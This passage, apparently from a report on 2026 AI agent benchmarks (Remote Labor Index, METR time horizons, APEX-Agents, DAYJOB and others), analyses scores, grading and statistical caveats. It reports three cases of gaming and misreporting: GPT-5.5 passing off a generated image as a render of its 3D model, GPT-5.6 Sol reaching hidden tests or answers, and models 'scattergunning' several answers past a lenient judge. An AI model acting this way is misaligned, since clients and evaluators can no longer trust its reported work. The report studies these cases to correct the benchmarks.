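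A wrong move in a game usually loses the player only a few points. The player can often undo it or restart the level, whereas an agent at work may have deleted a file or sent an email to a client. The games also change only when the player moves, so nothing like the message that changes the expenses claim in OSWorld 2.0 can interrupt them.

ARC-AGI-3 provides no colleagues to consult or documents to check, and its designers deliberately excluded cultural conventions. Excluding them makes the test fairer to people from different backgrounds, but it also removes the unstated norms that office work depends on. In an office, an agent can't safely learn by experiment which old documents to keep.

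## Remote Labor Index: freelance projects judged against the paid professional's work

In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), agents attempt projects that freelancers have already completed, and human graders decide whether a client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the top score was 41.3%, from Claude Fable 5.2.

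Like GDPval, RLI compares models with experienced professionals on self-contained tasks, but models have done far worse on it. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, but scored 2.5% on RLI at a medium setting. The lower setting can hardly explain such a wide gap, most of which probably comes from differences in the kind of work.

### 240 projects from the freelance market

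Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the benchmark. They recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for $41 on average (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The freelancers had logged an average of 2,341 hours each on the platform. The team added projects from other sources and kept 240. Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the professional's finished work.

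The projects took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. A few very long jobs, the longest of them 450 hours, raise the mean. Prices are similarly skewed, with a mean of $633 and a median of $200.

Most of the projects produce something to look at or listen to, such as a video, a 3D model, a building plan, a logo or a piece of music. Brand and Burnham attribute this to the requirement that graders be able to inspect the work in a web viewer. The index also excludes content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and they would have added little information. It leaves out work that requires conversations with a client, work done in teams, and work whose results can't be judged for weeks, such as search-engine optimisation.

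A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work, because the index leaves out some kinds of work. Including writing would probably raise the score, but client meetings and teamwork might well lower it.

Reviewers checked that each project's brief and files contained all the information needed, and the original prompts told agents not to ask questions. RLI is therefore a weak test of whether an agent notices a missing fact or an outdated price list, but a better test of whether it can tell that its own work isn't good enough to send.

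### How graders decide

Three graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and rate it worse than the freelancer's and unacceptable to a reasonable client, as good as the freelancer's and acceptable, or better. They don't penalize the agent for leaving out something minor that the freelancer also left out. The automation rate is the share of projects that get one of the top two ratings by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but dropped this approach because a design could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

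The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work ties with or beats the freelancer's, so a score under 50%, such as 41.3%, is below the standard of the freelancers' work in the benchmark. But that standard is somewhat higher than the market's, because the team kept only projects that the freelancer had completed successfully, while people who hire freelancers sometimes get poor work back.

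In the original study, graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Because almost all the work failed, this is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time.

The team's other checks are better evidence. The researchers re-examined every piece of work that graders had passed, and they re-graded 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no acceptable work among the rejections. With a sample of 50, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the top score at the time, so the best agent of 2025 may have deserved a few points more.

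Graders spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, with a limit of 20. That was enough when the flaws were glaring, but 20 minutes may be too short to find a subtle fault in a week's worth of 3D modelling. If graders still work to that limit, they may rate the newest models slightly too highly.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The scores up to July 2026 come from the evaluators' leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the later ones come from Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

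| Reported | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
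| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale Labs lists the same scores for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other. Fable 5.2's lead of 20 points is much too large to be chance, because the margin of error on its score, with 240 projects, is about six points either way.

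Some reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, graders had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% matches 35 passes out of 218. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Anthropic later restored access, and the lower figure of 15.8% probably includes those projects, since it matches three more passes out of the 22.

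### Better models or better elicitation

The first agents had sessions of one hour by default and little of the software that designers use. They spent an average of $2.34 per project, and none reached the $30 cap. Brand and Burnham suspected that this setup understated what the models could do. But the team told them it had installed more programs and considerably extended the time limit before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only 3.75%.

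The July setup was much more extensive. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D work, FreeCAD for engineering drawings and Kdenlive for video. Agents had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. Claude and OpenAI models ran in their companies' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with an added tool for clicking and typing in ordinary programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

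The evaluators also added a second agent as a critic. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work, and the two repeat the process until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improved results, but does not say by how much.

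The evaluators published no score for an older model in the July setup, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4.17% to 6.25% or 8.33% came from the setup. The rise amounts to five or ten more projects, and a critic and more time to work could plausibly account for all of them.

The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is stronger evidence that the model itself improved. Both ran in the same harness, and Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, but mainly because each word it processes costs more. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is the largest, from 43 projects to 99. Anthropic's table doesn't list the harness or the budget for either score, so a better setup may explain part of the gain. But Fable 5.2 ran at "high effort", which is not its top setting, so it may be able to score above 41.3%.

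If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each success would have cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), more than the $633 a freelancer earned per project on average. The actual cost was lower because the evaluators chose a cap that most runs wouldn't reach. A client would still have had to pay someone to check which projects were done well.

### The apartment and the fake render

One of the ten public projects is an apartment redesign that took the freelancer 22 hours. The client supplies a scanned floor plan from the property register, site photographs and some measurements. The agent has to trace the plan to scale, design three versions of the bathroom and six furniture layouts, then draw plans for the lighting, sockets, flooring and toilet of the chosen version. The toilet must stay where it is, and the new drawings must use feet and inches, although the scanned plan is metric.

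For each bathroom, the client wants a 3D model and at least three renders, which are realistic pictures that software generates from the model using its dimensions and materials.

GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block without surface materials. A client who chose tiles from the picture would have had no matching design to give to a builder.

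The Center for AI Safety calls the render faked. GPT-5.5 may have meant to pass off the picture as a view of its design, or it may have treated the picture and the 3D file as separate deliverables. A rubric that only counted files and checked image sizes could have given it credit for both. Either way, the model did not act on the reason a client asks for a render, which is a failure of contextual judgement as well as of 3D modelling.

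Of the new models, Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model, but the evaluators still wouldn't have accepted its work as finished. They also wouldn't have accepted its redesign of an engagement ring for a client who wanted a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The ring was far better than earlier models' attempts, but close up, the prongs that hold the stone were rounded and carelessly made.

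### Failures and successes

These faults are subtler than those found in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues sorted graders' written reasons from about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some work had more than one fault. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. A house looked different from one view to the next, and some drawings were childlike arrangements of basic shapes.

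A person would notice many of these faults on opening the file. The researchers attribute a large share of the failures to agents' inability to check and fix their work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking around an architectural model or playing the game.

The early successes were in audio, image generation, report writing and data visualisation. Manus made two Halloween advertisements for Facebook that graders accepted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed an interactive web visualisation. An agent can do these jobs mostly with code or a single call to an image generator, without operating design software. The July examples show gains beyond these kinds of work. In a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, for instance, the newer models' animation was smoother and better synchronised with the voiceover.

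### A model judge that passed too much work

The evaluators also built a model judge, an agent that opened both pieces of work in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the model's version. They adjusted its pass threshold until its overall pass rate on four older agents matched the 3.3% given by human judges. Then they ran it on two models it had not judged before.

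| Work graded | Human graders | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, and people passed 15. Even if the judge passed all 15 of those, it also passed at least 28 that people had rejected, so it was wrong about most of the projects it passed.

The Center for AI Safety explains that grading this work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom render, for example, a judge has to open the 3D project and examine the shape of the room. An agent that can't reliably operate the software tends to judge by the picture instead.

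The calibration was also fragile. Older agents' work was mostly so poor that even a careless judge could reject it, so a threshold that gave the right pass rate there had hardly been tested on work that only looked professional. The worker-critic arrangement may have made this problem worse, though the evaluators don't discuss it. The agent had already revised the July projects to satisfy another model before the judge saw them, so the remaining faults were likely to be ones that models overlook.

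The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That supports using model judges to compare models with each other, as GDPval-AA does. But the judge's verdicts would have been a badly misleading measure of how often a client would accept the work.

### Longer projects were not harder

Brand and Burnham gave two reasons for the low scores of early 2026: the projects take people a long time, and models are worse at images, sound and video than at text. The July results count against the first reason, because models succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken freelancers longer.

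Models still could not do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a fast-moving game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. The evaluators therefore did not calculate time horizons for RLI, since that method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models.

The evidence for a flat line is not strong. GPT-5.5 passed only 15 projects, so when we split them into several groups by length, one or two more passes can change the slope. Freelancers reported their own hours, often in round numbers, and 16% of the projects have no recorded time. Mixing fields could also hide a pattern. Long animations may well be harder for a model than short ones, even if a long coding project is easier than a short music transcription.

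Still, a strong link between length and difficulty should have shown up across projects ranging from a few hours to several hundred. Its absence suggests the gap between GDPval and RLI has more to do with the type of work than with its length. It also means 41.3% can't be converted into a number of hours. Someone deciding whether to give a job to Fable 5.2 would do better to ask what software the job needs and whether the agent can see or hear its own mistakes.

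## METR: task length, and judgement without quick feedback

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures what a model can do by how many hours the same tasks take a person. This suits software tasks because models fail more often on the ones that take people longer. The RLI evaluators chose not to use this kind of measure for freelance projects. By November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. When METR gave models work that no script can check, such as designing new tests of AI, they did much worse.

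### From success rates to hours

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not the time an agent can work alone. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one, so an agent that solves 1,000 one-hour maths problems has done a one-hour task 1,000 times.

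METR runs an agent six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the formula. Written in terms of the model's 50% horizon *h*, it is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *p* is the model's chance of success, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%.

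Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and *β* is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. Each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8, so the model has a 65% chance on a five-hour task. At the 80% horizon, *t*, the odds of success are 4 to 1. Since ln 4 is 1.39, log₂(10 / *t*) = 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.31, so *t* = 10 / 2^2.31, or about two hours. This is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and it is the more useful figure for a company that needs dependable work.

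The curve averages over tasks, and a model's results on any one task tend to be more clear-cut. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would have turned only some of the failures into successes.

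### The people who set the human times

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them doing the tasks. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

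METR compares these professionals to new hires or freelance contractors, because they know their field but have never seen the code and have no earlier conversations about the project to draw on. Someone who has maintained a program for years might fix in 20 minutes a fault that takes a newcomer two hours, most of it spent reading. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

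METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. This makes them fair to both newcomers and models but, as with the GDPval tasks, leaves little room for contextual judgement. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

A time horizon also can't show by itself that a model is better than people at a task. The human time comes only from successful attempts, so it doesn't show how many people failed. A model that completes half of the ten-hour tasks may do better or worse than a new hire, depending on how often the new hire would finish them.

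### Why the older tasks ran out at 16 hours

By early 2026 models were completing nearly all of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the set took 16 hours or more.

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If a model completes most tasks of up to 16 hours, the estimate depends on the five longer tasks, where one more success raises the observed success rate by 20 percentage points.

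Repeated runs of the same task tend to give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Six runs on each of five tasks therefore provide much less information than one run on each of 30 different tasks.

The effect was already visible in Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee, did not take the 12 hours literally and called the benchmark nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

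Even the estimates of shorter horizons depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, which were wide.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating made the shortage of long tasks worse. An agent cheats, in METR's sense, when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, sometimes got at hidden tests or answers. METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

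| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, which is absurd as a measurement. Scoring a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success requires guessing whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempt avoids that guess, but here it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

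METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models in software and research. The 11.3-hour figure is probably the most relevant for someone deciding whether to use the agent, because a program that passes the test without working correctly is useless to them. But it is a poor guide to what the model could do if it tried to solve every task. METR also thinks that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different time horizon.

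### About a working week

METR needed longer tasks, and in November it published results that included them, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended work.

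*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

METR's first chart, in March 2025, had a doubling time of seven months, or growth of a little over threefold a year. Most of the acceleration since then had already appeared by January 2026, when METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November figure of about 110 days lies between the two, which suggests that the faster pace has continued rather than that growth has sped up again.

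The pace still surprised people who follow the subject closely. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A working week is roughly 40 hours, so progress reached the upper end of that forecast more than a month before the year ended. The comparison is approximate because the November tasks differ from those Cotra had in mind.

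Models released since GPT-6 Astra may have moved the figure further. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a tester can check. It based this mainly on a contest to make a small language model train faster, but also on information supplied by Anthropic, so only part of the evidence was independent.

Adding longer tasks introduced a new weakness, because most of the human times in the updated set are estimates. Paying several engineers to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and some would give up. An expert's estimate is cheaper, but it may be wrong by a large factor, and the estimates for long tasks could all be too high or all be too low.

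### How much the hours mean

An outside reanalysis suggests that METR's doubling time depends less on accurate human times than the horizons themselves do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a writer on LessWrong, lets the human times vary instead of treating them as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

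Such an error does not change the doubling time, because it affects all the models alike. If every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon is doubled too, and the ratio between last year's horizon and this year's stays the same. The trend could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

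METR averages only the times from successful human attempts, although a person who gave up after five hours would presumably have needed longer. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need, since a professional who knew the project would be faster. These corrections don't really conflict, because the first improves the estimate for newcomers and the second changes the comparison to insiders.

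Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, question the assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder for a model than a two-minute one. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both look like tenfold progress on the chart.

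Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks more accurately than METR's method did, on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the finding hardly affects the estimates for current models. They don't dispute the exponential growth.

Their warning about longer tasks is more important now. The older set stopped at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate beyond that. If week-long tasks are mostly day-long tasks with more repetition, a model that can do day-long tasks might need little extra ability to do week-long ones. Difficulty could also rise faster if very long jobs require a kind of planning that shorter ones don't.

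Outside software, how long a task takes people can be unrelated to how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried to measure horizons for understanding video, human time poorly predicted whether models succeeded. The flat pattern across freelance projects is another example. A horizon of a working week measured on METR's kinds of tasks should not be applied to a week of animation or office work.

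### Code that passes the tests

An automatic check can also accept work that a person would send back. In follow-up research, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it graded their work as a whole instead of automatically. A program may produce the right output and still be hard to read, lack documentation or break something the tests don't cover.

SWE-bench asks agents to fix reported problems in real open-source software and uses automated tests to decide whether they have succeeded. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the people who maintain the software rejected half of the changes that had passed these tests, because the code quality was poor or the changes broke the project's conventions.

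Suppose maintainers would reject half of an agent's passing work at every task length. An agent that passes the tests 60% of the time would then produce acceptable work 30% of the time. It could reach 50% only on tasks where it always passed the tests, so its horizon for acceptable work would be far shorter than the published one.

The real loss is probably smaller for METR's tasks, which are often standalone and have fewer conventions to break. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, and an agent could fix some of the rejected code after a round of comments. Still, following a project's conventions is part of working on it, and this takes contextual judgement because the conventions are often visible only in the existing code.

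### Shorter horizons inside companies

OpenAI reported on 18 November that its models do less well on real tasks from its own employees than on the easier, verifiable tasks in METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) quantified the difference using internal data from OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations to METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours.

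Errors in the human times can't explain a gap of that size. An error of the kind ErnestScribbler considered would lower the ratio from 33 to about 14. The extrapolations are weaker evidence, because they convert a combined score from many benchmarks into hours and are not METR's own measurements of those models.

The 80% threshold also makes the internal figures very sensitive to bad tasks. If a fifth of the requests at some length are impossible or too vague to complete, no model can do better than 80% there, and a person would fail some of those requests too. METR removes such tasks from its tests, but an employee may not know that a request is impossible until someone has tried it.

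Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about current AI. That goes too far as a criticism of the measurement, because METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. But it is a good objection to forecasts that apply the software horizon to research in general. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the doubling time of 3.6 months won't describe ordinary work at these companies either.

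### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

In one judgement task in METR's November update, models designed AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is realistic research work. A designer has to decide what is worth measuring, foresee how a model might pass without having the ability being tested, and keep the cost reasonable. A flaw may appear only after weeks of running the test.

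Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These statements can both be true if "borderline" describes the best designs measured against a minimum standard, and METR wants more than that before it spends time on a test. Faisal reads the result this way, as promising but not yet usable.

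Finding no useful designs is stronger evidence the more designs the staff scored, but neither report gives that number. If they had scored ten, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 26%, while with 100 the limit would be about 3%. Faisal notes that there are few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them.

The standard was also demanding. METR's researchers judged whether a design would help them, knowing which questions they want to answer and which ideas they have already tried. A new hire asked to propose an evaluation in the first week might well produce nothing that METR wanted to run. METR compares models with newcomers for the time horizons, but it did not judge newcomers' designs alongside the models' here. The result therefore shows that models fell short of what METR needs, and it is weaker evidence that they fell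 short of people.

The other main judgement task, scoring philosophical arguments, does have a human comparison, and models did worse than people. The arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used in September as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5. If so, people's ratings were the standard for judging the models' scores.

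### Whether slow feedback is the reason

Reinforcement learning may explain the contrast. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and adjusts according to a score. Code and mathematics suit it well because a program can check the answer within seconds. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then people may disagree, so there is little feedback to train on.

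*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), another test of research judgement, supports the same conclusion. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues asked models to choose the better proposal in each of the 92 pairs with confident preferences. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

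With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about plus or minus ten points, so the model may have been doing little better than guessing. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is too large to be due to chance alone, although the human figure is also an uncertain estimate. Fable 5 is also no longer the best model.

Such tests treat human opinion as the correct answer, so a model that was better than the researchers at spotting which project would succeed would lose a point every time it disagreed with them. TASTE can therefore show whether a model shares experts' taste, but not whether its taste is better. To find that out, someone would have to carry out the proposals and see which ones succeeded. The philosophical arguments would have the same problem if people's ratings are the standard, and no experiment can settle whether an argument is good.

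The results make it fairly likely that the models of 2026 are weaker at judging research than at writing code that passes a test. The cause is less clear. Anyone designing an evaluation lacks quick feedback, but a model also lacks the staff's knowledge of past projects. Either could explain a useless design. METR could separate the two by giving its notes on earlier evaluations to some models and not others. If the notes removed most of the weakness, a company could improve its agents' judgement just by giving them better access to its records.

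Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Opus 5.5's rating suggests that models are improving at evaluation design, but no one can calculate a doubling time from a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above". A few more grades from the same staff, on designs by both people and models, would make the next comparison much easier to interpret.

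## Long professional projects with scattered files: APEX-Agents, AA-Briefcase, Agents' Last Exam and DAYJOB

Four benchmarks from 2026 test agents on professional work that depends on a project's files, and the instructions often leave out part of what the work involves. The models that designed evaluations for METR may have failed because they lacked the staff's background knowledge. In these four benchmarks, most of the background is in the project's files, but the agent has to look for it.

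The best agent passes 82% of the tasks on APEX-Agents, but the best on DAYJOB passes about a quarter. Differences in grading could explain much of that gap. None of the four benchmarks includes a human pass rate with its results, so they show how far agents fall short of a written standard but not whether professionals would do better.

### Short requests and crowded folders

Mercor, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, built APEX-Agents around 33 invented projects. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out each project (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). They took roles such as partner or analyst, with one person playing the client, and left behind an average of 166 files per project, including emails, spreadsheets and slides. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete only by using those files.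 One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts. Most tasks (88%) need only a written reply.

AA-Briefcase has fewer tasks and much more clutter. Its 91 tasks belong to four multi-week projects in areas such as data science and corporate strategy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some sources contradict each other. The agent has to produce things like a financial model or a board presentation.

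DAYJOB, from the data company Surge AI, has very short requests. They average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026, *DAYJOB*). The shortest request is only for "a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M", a morbidity and mortality meeting at which hospital staff review deaths and complications. The agent has to work out from the files what the document should contain.

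A DAYJOB folder holds 20 files on average in healthcare and 26 in finance, while a GDPval task comes with about one. Some of the files are useless, such as the fire-drill records in one nursing-home chart. Others are out of date. In one finance task, a bank memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but a screenshot of a later chat message from the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25%, so an agent that relies on the memo uses the wrong rate.

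*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers far more kinds of work, with 1,490 tasks across 55 fields drawn from experts' past projects. An agent might have to simulate the moulding of a plastic part, lay out a circuit board or calculate legal fees from a billing register. The experts specify the input files, the software and the expected result, so the difficulty comes more from carrying out specialised work from start to finish than from an incomplete request.

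Sun and colleagues built the test because AI kept beating benchmarks with little visible effect on core industries. The test also bears on forecasts that agents would surpass people at almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027. If those were right, agents should at least match specialists on most of these tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks and fields | Time a person needs | Grading | Best score | People scored on the same tasks? |
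|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 480, cut to 240 in version 1.1; banking, consulting, law | 1.4 hours, measured on 96 tasks | Model judge; every criterion (about 4 per task at first) | 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026) | Experts did 96 tasks, but no pass rate |
| AA-Briefcase | 91; data science, product management, operations, strategy | Not given | Rubric, plus comparisons with other models' work | Every criterion on 3% of tasks (Claude Fable 5, June 2026); 66.1% of criteria on version 1.1 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | No |
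| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490, of which version 1.1 uses 122; 55 fields | Original projects took days or weeks | Mostly scripts; full credit needed to pass | 47.5% on version 1.1 (GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026) | No human score beside the results |
| DAYJOB | 130; 50 in healthcare, 80 in finance | 13.6 hours in healthcare, 16.6 in finance (estimates) | Model judge; every criterion (median 47.5 and 57.5) | 24.7% in healthcare, 23.9% in finance (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) | No |

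### Better agents and a clearer test

In January 2026, the best agent on APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks. By autumn, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. Agents improved a great deal in those months, but Mercor also changed the test.

The top score on the original version fell in the summer. Mercor had announced Gemini 3.5 Flash as the leader with 49.6%, but Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* names Claude Opus 5 as the new leader with 43.5%. Findings by Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, probably explain the drop. In early July they discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to a question that had only one. The judge checked whether the right answer was present, so extra wrong answers were not penalised. Mercor removed the scores of models that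 did this, probably including the 49.6%.

Bennett and colleagues call this habit "scattergunning". A banker valuing a company doesn't usually submit one model based on the median and another based on the mean. The project's files show which to use, and an agent that submits both leaves the client to work out which is right, even if offering both can look like honest caution.

In version 1.1, a hedged answer to a rubric item scores zero. Mercor also cut the set to 80 tasks per field, repaired the agents' tools and added missing information to the project files. Bennett and colleagues say that the clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the rise from 24% to 82% overstates the agents' progress. Comparisons within one version are safer. On the original test, the leading score rose from 24.0% to 43.5% in about six months. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon is almost 14 points ahead of Claude Fable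 5.1, which led with 68.6% in September.

Agents were less dependable than these scores suggest. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model when version 1.1 came out, passed 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

### Looking for what nobody mentioned

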